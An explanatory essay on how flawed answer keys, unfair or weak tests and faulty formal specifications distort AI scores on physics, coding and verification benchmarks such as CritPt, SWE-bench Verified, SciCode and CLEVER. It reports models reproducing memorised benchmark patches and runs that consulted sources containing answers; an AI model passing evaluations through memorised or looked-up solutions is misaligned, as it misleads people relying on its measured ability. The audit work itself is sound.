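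Repairing CritPt's questions made little difference. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges before the experts changed any of them, and 87.5% after they repaired 19 and dropped two. The choice of challenges can't explain the jump from 32.3% on 70 challenges to 82.6% either. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges is equivalent to 22.6 correct answers, and even if all of these were among the 56, the score on those would be only 40%. At least 42 points of the jump must therefore come from differences between the two evaluations.

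Ansari and colleagues suspect that CritPt's official grader is at fault, since they had seen similar grading programs fail on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because CritPt's reference answers are secret. The reviewers instead solved the challenges themselves and used their solutions as the key. GPT-5.6-Sol also worked with software tools in the new runs, which may have helped it. Zhu and colleagues, who made CritPt, could settle this by grading the new answers one by one against the official key.

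The AI company Anthropic audited CritPt separately and had experts correct 31 of its questions. Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5.1, scored 88.4% on the corrected version. This supports the view that many questions needed correcting, but it doesn't show how often the official grader was wrong, because Anthropic used a different model, judge and set of corrections.

Regrading also widened the spread of scores, as removing false rejections should. Ansari and colleagues tested three openly available models as well, for a total of six. The six models' original CritPt scores ranged from 5% to 32%, and their corrected scores ranged from 28% to 88%, with the models in the same order.

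### Were the auditors too generous?

Physics PhD students reviewed the 250 failures, seeing for each one the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and a preliminary review by an AI system. The AI output could have anchored their judgment, because a fluent derivation is easier to follow than to refute, and a reviewer who has just read that the reference answer is wrong may look for reasons to agree. The team could not measure this effect because it had no reviewers who judged the questions without seeing any AI output.

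Two students reviewed 196 of the cases and chose different labels in 56 of them (29%), which a third review then settled. In most of these disputes, one student blamed the question or its key and the other blamed the grader. In 22, one student blamed the model and the other didn't. Even if all 22 had been decided against the model, it would be responsible for at most 34 of the 250 failures (14%). So the disputes alone can't overturn the main result, but a bias that both reviewers shared could.

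The risk is greatest on HLE-Physics, where the reviewers usually had to decide whether a specialised question was well posed and its answer right, rather than just compare two formulas. They also had to pick one of the three labels, although they could skip some questions outside their field.

The team took more precautions with CritPt and CMT-Benchmark. It asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution, and the CritPt reviewers were faculty members or researchers endorsed by faculty. But each problem had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools. A reviewer who works out an answer with a model's help is more likely to agree with another model, including when both are wrong.

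The students had reviewed only 12 of the 116 questions left in HLE-Physics. The other 104 stayed because the grader had accepted one of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers to each in the earlier run. The corrected set therefore consists mostly of questions the model had already shown it could answer, which raises its score compared with the earlier run and gives it some advantage over its competitors. Some of the 104 may also have wrong reference answers that the model happened to match.

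### What other audits found in Humanity's Last Exam

Other evidence also suggests that HLE contains many faulty questions. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's makers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), gave lower estimates of the share of disputed answers: 15.4% overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one reviewer's disagreement is enough to count an answer as disputed.

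The way Phan and colleagues chose their questions helps explain these figures. They kept a question only if leading models failed it, and did not require reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 95. The filter throws out 76 sound questions and keeps 19. It also keeps the 5 faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong reference answer. Faulty questions therefore rise from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the exam. The share would be higher if stronger models did the filtering.

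*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba project, checked all 2,500 questions, including those that models had answered as expected. Two outside teams of experts and a group of internal reviewers found 668 questions sound, repaired 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain. The repairs raised models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items where the experts had changed the question or the answer. GPT-5.2's score on those items rose from 14% to 52%.

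On physics, Zhai and colleagues were more cautious than the Yale-led team. Among the physics questions that did not pass their first check, they judged 30% of the problem statements valid and left most of the others undecided, typically because the notation was ambiguous or the author had taken a convention for granted. Some of the 86 HLE-Physics questions that the students labelled as benchmark errors may be of this kind. Dropping a question that experts can't agree on is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model answered it correctly.

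### The mistakes that remained

GPT-5.6-Sol makes more mistakes than the audit's count of model errors might suggest. The students found only 8 on HLE-Physics, but a question reached them only after every attempt had failed. On the corrected set, the judge model still rejected 99 of 464 attempts. The model solved 91% of those questions at least once in four attempts, so it often gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Someone who asks it only once has no way of knowing which attempt they got. (Some of the 99 may be due to undetected faults in the questions or to the judge.)

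Ansari and colleagues looked more closely at 45 questions, from all six benchmarks, that the model answered correctly at most once in four attempts.

Sometimes the model does the physics correctly but answers a related question instead of the one asked. One problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors, which are whole numbers, of three diagrams from quantum field theory. In all four attempts the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but instead of their sum, 192, it reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, about 0.09. It may have done this because physicists divide a diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, which makes the sum of the reciprocals the more familiar quantity. In all four attempts at a problem about light from a sodium lamp passing through two slits, the model used a wavelength it had been told not to use.

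It also overlooks cases that a question allows. One CMT-Benchmark problem includes a claim that a system is superconducting. The claim fails if electrons can't hop between sites, and the question allows a hopping strength of zero. The model accepted the claim every time. On a CritPt challenge, it left out the complex phases of some parameters. One attempt assumed that these parameters were real numbers, which removes terms that can change the sign of the answer.

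In other cases the model applies a valid result outside its scope. When a projectile explodes in flight, the centre of mass of the fragments keeps following the original path while they are all in the air. The model used this to relate the fragments' landing points. But the fragments can land at different times, and then those points aren't their positions at any single moment. In another problem, three attempts used a minus sign that is correct in the paper it came from but wrong here, because the paper calculates a slightly different quantity.

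A grader that checks only final answers can catch all of these mistakes, provided that the reference answer is right.

### When the model corrects the answer key

A month after the audit, Chandra and colleagues released TheoPhysEval, whose numerical answers the previous section described. Specialists contributed its 50 unpublished problems, and a world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. Contributors sometimes used an unpublished result from their notes, but more often they changed the setting of a calculation from a recent paper. One problem moves a paper's calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, and one of its authors needed about a day to redo it. Unlike HLE's makers, the team didn't reject problems just because a model could solve them.

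The team tested five agents, each a model with software that lets it write and run programs. The agents could also search the web on the "realistic" track but not on the "isolated" track. Each agent attempted each of the 50 problems once per track.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
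| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Small differences in this table mean little. GLM did worse with web search mainly because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the others. If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, 49 correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Chandra and colleagues take the small effect of web access as a sign that the models have memorised much of the research literature, because several problems need formulas that a person would have to look up.

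The reported errors resemble those in the Yale-led audit. Gemini and GLM applied the published five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional black-hole problem. In another problem, Opus used starting values from a related paper instead of those given in the question. With web search, Astra failed only the problem that asked for a differential equation that produces a given curve. No agent solved that problem, and its intended solution depends on a loose reading of the question.

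Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Astra initially scored nearly 90%, before its score was revised to 49. The researchers had shown it the human-written solutions to the problems it had apparently got wrong and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts who had contributed these problems checked, agreed and corrected their answers. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admitted that one of the wrong answers was his.

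This is better evidence than an outside reviewer's verdict, because the contributors knew their own problems better than almost anyone and had no obvious reason to favor the model's answers over their own. It also means the test's original answer key was less accurate than the model it was supposed to measure.

A small calculation shows what happens to such a test. Let k be the share of reference answers that are correct and m the share of the model's answers that are correct. Assume that the errors fall on different questions at random, and that a wrong answer never matches a wrong key. The model then gets a mark only when both are right:

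score = k × m

With k = 0.9 and m = 0.98, the score is 88.2%. The model and the key disagree on the remaining 11.8% of questions: only the key is wrong on 9.8%, only the model on 1.8%, and both on 0.2%. The key alone is therefore wrong in 83% of the disagreements. For a weaker model with m = 0.6, that share would be only 13%. An unchanged key can therefore seem good enough for years and then become the main source of apparent errors as models improve.

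If only a fraction k of a test's answer key is correct, a model that reasons correctly can score no higher than k. A model that shares the experts' misconceptions can score higher because it also matches the key where the key is wrong.

Having experts recheck the answer key wherever a strong model disagrees with it removes many of these errors, but it misses mistakes that the key and the model share. These corrections can therefore raise the model's score but almost never lower it. Shared mistakes are a real possibility in TheoPhysEval because some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems.

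Makers of other tests now work in a similar way. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where contributors wrote hard questions and tried them on five models. After reading the models' replies, many revised their questions and some revised their answers. At the end, the authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved. But the workshop also had two safeguards that don't depend on a model's failure. Contributors had to write out a full solution, which exposed several mistakes, and they could all read and dispute one another's questions.

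Finding the errors that a model and an answer key share requires checking answers on which the two agree. For TheoPhysEval, a second specialist would have to solve some of the problems without seeing either answer. At up to a day per problem, this would be feasible for a sample if the organisers could find the specialists. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before AI agents, few people had both the physics and the numerical skills to solve the black-hole problem.

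## Do passing tests show that a program is correct?

Two programmers who solve the same task rarely write the same code, so a grader can't compare a program with a reference answer as it would compare two formulas. Instead, it runs the program on test inputs and compares each output with the one the test's author expects, much as CritPt does with its most complicated formulas. This doesn't require understanding the code, and a whole set of tests often runs in seconds.

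But each test covers a single input. A function of two 64-bit whole numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many for any computer to try. A set of tests is therefore a partial specification. It defines what the program should do only on the inputs that someone chose.

The median of a list of numbers is the middle number when the list is sorted or, if the list has an even length, the average of the middle two. Suppose a programmer forgets the second case and writes a function that sorts the list and returns the middle number for an odd length and the upper of the middle two for an even length.

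| List | Function returns | True median |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 2, 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

This function passes every test on a list of odd length, so even a thousand such tests would not expose the mistake. It can also pass a test on a list of four numbers if the middle two are equal. The last row of the table exposes the mistake.

Tests can also reject a correct program. Suppose the task is to "write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers", and one test supplies an empty list and requires the error message "median of an empty list is undefined". A program that finds every median correctly but reports "no data" for an empty list fails this test. The required message is not in the task description, so a programmer could match it only by luck.

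### How SWE-bench Verified came about

Both faults turned up in the benchmark that AI companies used most to measure programming ability. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone reports a bug or a missing feature in an "issue". A programmer then writes a patch, or change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and writes its own patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see.

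- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass once the original repair is in place. They check whether the patch fixes the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the original repair. They check whether the patch has broken anything else.

A patch counts as correct only if it passes both sets. Collecting the tests took the benchmark's makers little work, because the projects' own programmers had already written them. But those programmers wrote the new tests to check one particular patch.

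OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where an issue reports that a function ignores a setting named "copy". To pass the tests, a patch must make the function issue an exact two-sentence warning that includes the version in which support for the setting will end. The maintainers chose this wording in a discussion that the model cannot see.

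OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's makers to remove such tasks. They had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each. The developers rated from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, and a single rating of 2 or 3 excluded a task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. After excluding 68.3% of the tasks overall, OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new benchmark, up from 16% of the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from dropping hard tasks.

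This review mostly looked for tests that would reject correct programs. The developers had no rating for tests that were too easy to pass, and could mention them only in a comment field.

### Why OpenAI stopped using it

By 2025 the best models solved about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified, and then progress slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a best score of 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged.

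They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch doesn't need. One task concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description doesn't mention, so a patch that solves the problem without defining a function by that name fails before the tests run.

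In another 18.8% the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. In one such task, from the algebra program SymPy, the description reports that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic misses the solution x = 0. The original patch also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported issue but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

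The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, less than three percentage points above the best score at the time.

A model can still pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original patch. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning stated that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

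OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task over 15 turns, to see what they remembered. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of the description and the original patch, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Because GPT-5 had the original patches and could have given the answers away, a judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks and OpenAI's staff reviewed them by hand.

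These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks during training, but not how much of a model's score came from memory. Memory helps most on the tasks with unfair tests, because a model can't work out through programming skill that a function must be named get_annotation. A higher score could therefore reflect better programming or better memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

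### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter checked the tasks, tests and failed attempts and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each one, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

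If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete patches can pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

Weak tests were also the fault on which the two reviews differed most. The engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Both figures are probably too low, because a wrongly accepted patch, unlike a wrongly rejected one, leaves no failure for an auditor to investigate.

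### Tests that only a physicist could correct

Tests of scientific programs have these faults and also depend on the conventions that complicate physics answers. SciCode, a benchmark of research problems from mathematics and the natural sciences, splits each problem into steps. The model writes a function for each step, and a program compares the function's numerical output with a reference answer. Later steps build on earlier ones, and the model gets credit for a whole problem only if every step passes. In mid-2026 the strongest models all scored about 60% on the steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than its predecessor.

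In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) traced this plateau to the benchmark. They reworked the science in each of its 65 test problems and found 263 defects. Of these, 192 caused correct programs to fail, and recognising 150 of those 192 required knowledge of the relevant physics or mathematics.

Unstated conventions are the largest group of scientific defects, with 77 cases. One task asks for a standard way of splitting a matrix into two factors. Flipping the sign of one column in the first factor and one entry in the second leaves their product unchanged, but the test accepted only one of the two versions. Other tests were too exact. One required agreement to one part in 10¹⁵, which is so close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic that harmless rounding differences could make a correct program fail. Another required a simulation of a helium atom to use random numbers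 in one particular order. Hu and colleagues changed that test to check whether the average energy is close enough to the atom's known energy.

They found only eight tests that were too lenient. One resembles the odd-length lists in the median example. It checks a procedure that should produce six independent vectors, but the starting vector is so symmetrical that only four can exist, so the test never exercises the last steps. There may be more such tests. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reviewed SciCode programs without seeing the tests. The paper examined a sample of 20 programs that had passed their tests but been flagged by the auditor. Some of the tests looked too weak to distinguish between different outputs, but the paper didn't establish which flags were right.

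Hu and colleagues dropped one problem that had no unique answer and corrected all the other defects. They then ran twelve models on both versions. The table gives the percentages for six of them.

| Model | Steps, before → after | Whole problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2 → 98.3 | 23.4 → 92.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5 → 97.2 | 17.2 → 87.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2 → 89.5 | 23.4 → 81.2 |
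| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9 → 89.9 | 26.6 → 79.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3 → 89.2 | 21.9 → 76.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3 → 83.7 | 9.4 → 68.8 |

The scores for whole problems rose more because a problem has four or five steps on average, and one faulty test is enough to fail the whole problem. The corrections also changed the ranking. Seed 2.1 Pro, which had solved the most whole problems on the original benchmark, came sixth on the corrected one. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

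This comparison is cleaner than most in the physics audit because Hu and colleagues changed only the benchmark and graded both versions the same way. For four of the models, they traced every newly passed step to a specific correction. However, they did all the reviewing themselves, with no outside check.

The models still make real mistakes. The main scores come from runs where the model also reads an expert's background notes. GPT-5.5 solved 90.6% of the whole problems with the notes and 65.6% without them. On one problem, three models ignored the unusual equations in the question and used the textbook ones, much as GPT-5.6-Sol applied familiar physics results where they didn't hold.

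### Would maintainers accept the patches?

The audits by OpenAI and by Hu and colleagues mainly found correct programs that failed the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for the opposite error by asking maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx (which produces documentation) and pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues, and 265 of these patches had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, and gave a reason.

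The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers evidently differ, or change their minds, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches were accepted for 34% of the issues would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were still unfit to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met roughly that standard, but the models' scores were again about half their test scores, so fussiness over final details can't explain the whole gap.

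Some of the rejected patches fixed the issue but were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the issue or broke something else, and the tests didn't detect the failure. Only the second group are false acceptances if the tests are meant to check what a program does, but both groups are if the tests are meant to predict whether a maintainer would want the code.

The study may understate the models' ability because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human patches had already been through review. But it may also overstate that ability, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a programmer to supply. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

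METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the hard tasks were faulty, but it looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing. Unfair tests are more common among such tasks, as wrong answer keys are among the physics problems that strong models fail. METR's sample included failures by older models, which often wrote bad patches.

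In an earlier, smaller study in 2025, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. None of the four test-passing patches they reviewed was fit to merge. Those tasks were much larger than the ones in the later study, with human patches that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17.

### Grading a patch as a maintainer would

Having a maintainer read every patch is too slow for routine testing. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to write maintainers' standards down in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, using projects they maintain. Each task has a rubric of weighted criteria, which graders check in several ways.

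| Question | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | It runs hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the patch |
| Do the project's existing checks still pass? | It runs the project's own commands for building and checking the code |
| Are the model's own tests any good? | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the patch stay within the task? | It checks which files changed and by how much |
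| Is the code readable and in the project's style? | A judge model reads the changes and scores them |

Adapting the tests is meant to prevent failures like the one in pylint. If a patch uses a name other than get_annotation, the language model edits the tests to match, and they then run as usual. An editing mistake could make a bad patch pass or a good one fail.

The median function shows why the model's own tests must fail on the old code. Suppose the task is to repair the function, and the model adds a test with the list 1, 2, 3. The old function already passes that test, so it can't show whether the repair worked. A test that expects 2.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4 fails on the old function, as it should. The check is still incomplete, since a test can also fail on the old code merely by calling a function that didn't exist yet.

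Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Suppose a rubric totals 10 points, with two blockers worth 3 points each and three lesser criteria worth 2, 1 and 1. A patch that misses only the 2-point criterion scores 80%, while one that misses only a blocker scores 0 instead of 70%. A model's score is the average over all tasks, with five attempts at each in the first version. The share of attempts that clear every blocker is at least as high as that score, because no attempt can earn more than 100%.

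Blockers can concern design as well as behaviour. One task asks for a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints every warning in a C++ project to the standard error output. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines to the error output directly. The user sees the same text as if every line had used the function. But if a maintainer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file, and the rest will still go to the error output. The task's author made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. Another maintainer might have merged it and asked for a fix later.

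Before any model is tested, each author checks the rubric for both kinds of grading error. They try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then write a valid solution that differs from the reference and check that it passes. Lu and colleagues report a false acceptance rate 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can't check this figure against the tasks, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Models might also look up solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the next version gave zero to runs that had consulted sources containing the answer.

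Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a careful programmer would infer from the code. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one function and a closely related function has the same bug, the patch should fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

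The new version also separates models more clearly. Kimi K3 was about 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and is 28 points behind on version 2.0.

Much of the gap between these scores and those on older benchmarks can come from harder tasks rather than from bad code that passes tests. In June 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. In the same comparison, Opus 4.8's FrontierCode score was 13.4%, which is its result on the 50 hardest tasks. It scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks. METR's study is better evidence on what tests miss, because maintainers and tests graded the same patches.

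### What "correct" means for a program

Calling a median function correct may mean only that it passes its tests. In a stricter sense, it is correct if it meets its specification, giving the right result for every permitted input. Someone must first define the right results, and even for a median this includes deciding what to do with an empty list. When there are too many inputs to try, tests alone can't show that the function meets its specification, but a machine-checked proof can.

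Whether code is fit to merge also depends on the project. A maintainer could reject a flawless median function because Python's standard library already has one.

Meeting a stricter standard doesn't guarantee that a program meets an easier one. A pylint patch can do everything the issue asks and still fail the tests because of a name. Maintainers also merge code that doesn't do what it should. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project had merged, and Cognition's reviews often found subtle cases that the merged code had missed. In one project, an AI agent auditing a task found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainer.

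## Can formal proof do for software and physics what it does for mathematics?

Unlike a set of tests, a formal proof can cover every possible input to a program. But as in mathematics, the formal statement it proves may not be what the author meant.

Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. The program fails if the specification also requires the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same numbers appearing the same number of times. Given 3, 1, 2, it would have to return 1, 2, 3.

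Small changes in the wording of a sorting specification can change which programs satisfy it. If the output must only "contain the same numbers" as the input, a program may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. If the output must be a permutation in which every number is larger than the one before, no program can sort 3, 1, 3 at all. If it must be a permutation in which no number is smaller than the one before, every list has exactly one correct output. This last specification still doesn't limit running time, so a program could satisfy it by trying every ordering until it found the sorted one, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

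### Proving a program correct

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a similar tool for Rust programs. Both are used roughly as follows.

1. The programmer writes the specification: what the function may assume about its input, and what it must guarantee about its output.
2. The programmer writes the code.
3. The programmer adds hints. The most important are loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time the program goes round a loop.
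4. The verifier turns all this into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. If it fails, the programmer corrects the code or adds hints.

Insertion sort, for example, takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each in its place among the earlier ones. A suitable invariant is that after i rounds the first i items are in order and the whole list is a permutation of the input. To prove the sort correct for lists of every length, the solver has to show that the invariant holds before the first round, that each round preserves it, and that it implies the specification once i equals the length of the list.

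In Lean, the programmer writes the function, a theorem stating that the function meets its specification, and a proof of that theorem. Automatic commands can find parts of the proof, but Lean's core program checks the finished proof regardless of who or what wrote it. With all three tools, a failed attempt at a proof doesn't show that the program is wrong, because a proof may exist that nobody has found.

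Engineers used formal verification long before language models could write code. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) mentions a verified compiler, CompCert, and verified arithmetic in commercial processors. Both have unusually clear specifications. A compiler must preserve the behaviour of the program it translates, and a processor must round its results correctly. Writing down everything a web framework should do is much harder.

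A proof can also fail to apply to the program that runs. For example, a median function may average the middle two numbers by adding them and halving the sum. This is correct for mathematical integers, but on a computer the sum of two large 64-bit numbers can be too large to fit in 64 bits. The proof covers this case only if the programmer has modelled that limit.

### Proofs have become easier than specifications

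Most benchmarks of verified programming supply the specification and ask the model for the rest. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), where "vericoding" means writing code together with a proof, GPT-5 solved 38% of 4,006 Lean tasks. On 782 Dafny programs that lacked only the hints, the best model succeeded on 89%. The choice of language made a large difference. On one set of 157 tasks, GPT-5 solved 76% in Dafny and 31% in Verus.

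Two Lean benchmarks also require the model to write the specification, which is harder to grade. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 short programming tasks, each with an English description, a reference program and a reference specification. An automatic prover tries to prove that the model's specification agrees with the reference, but it rarely succeeds, so grading mostly relies on tests. A typical task has 5 outputs that the specification should allow and 12 that it should rule out. For example, a test that checks whether the specification rules out an empty output for the input 3, 1, 2 would expose the faulty specification of sorting.

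*CLEVER* (2025) uses proof to check both a model's specification and its code. Given an English description of a function, the model writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes the function and proves that the code meets the reference. In the original tests, no system completed all four steps for more than one of the 161 problems.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the benchmark to three newer models working as agents, which could run Lean and revise their work. They concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. In 15 cases the reference had "and" where it needed "if". For a median function, a sensible specification is "if the list is not empty, the function returns its median". With "and", it becomes "the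 list is not empty, and the function returns its median", which is false for an empty list whatever the function does, so no function can meet it for all lists.

The table shows how the models did where the references were sound. The models had two attempts at each specification, under different instructions, and one attempt at each program.

| Model | Valid specification (of 80) | Proved specification equivalent to reference (of 80) | Proved program meets reference (of 78) |
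|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77 | 61 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 58 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 | 44 | 53 |

"Valid" means that the agent compared its specification with the reference and judged it a fair reading of the English. This is weaker evidence than a proof, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgments. The gap between the first two columns exists partly because an English description can have more than one fair reading, most often about which inputs count. For example, one specification may leave the result for an empty list open while another fixes it. Asking Claude for every admissible reading barely helped, as only 15 of the 290 further specifications matched a reference. When the models could instead prove their programs correct against their own specifications, Claude produced a valid specification and a proved program for 151 of 157 problems.

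Claude often proved programs correct against faulty specifications. Of the 104 programs it proved correct against CLEVER's reference specifications, 34 had a faulty one. All 104 proofs were sound, but those 34 showed that a program did something other than what the task's author wanted.

Proving two specifications equivalent can be just as meaningless. Under CLEVER's test, two specifications are equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other, so any two specifications that no program can meet count as equivalent. For example, a specification that requires a strictly increasing permutation of every list counts as equivalent to one that requires a list longer than itself. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a working program for each specification to show that it can be met.

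A formal proof can also require far more than the task does. One CLEVER problem uses the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. A short program can follow the sequence until it reaches 1, and it would pass tests. But proving that the program always finishes requires proving the Collatz conjecture, that every such sequence reaches 1, which was still open at the time of the audit.

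CLEVER's problems are single functions, so these results show little about large programs. Newer benchmarks are more demanding. Sosso and colleagues list VeriContest, which uses Verus to verify Rust programs, and VeriBench, where a model translates Python programs into Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, where the model completes or repairs proofs inside an existing Lean project.

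### Writing physics in Lean

Physics needs more than formal proof because planets and electrons, unlike programs, are not formal objects. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that people must judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended physics, and that experiments must show whether that physics describes nature.

As an example, they define a particle by a positive mass and a velocity, define its kinetic energy as ½mv², and prove that this energy is never negative. The theorem holds at any velocity, but the formula is accurate for real particles only at speeds far below the speed of light, c. At 0.9c, the formula gives 0.405mc², while the relativistic value is about 1.29mc².

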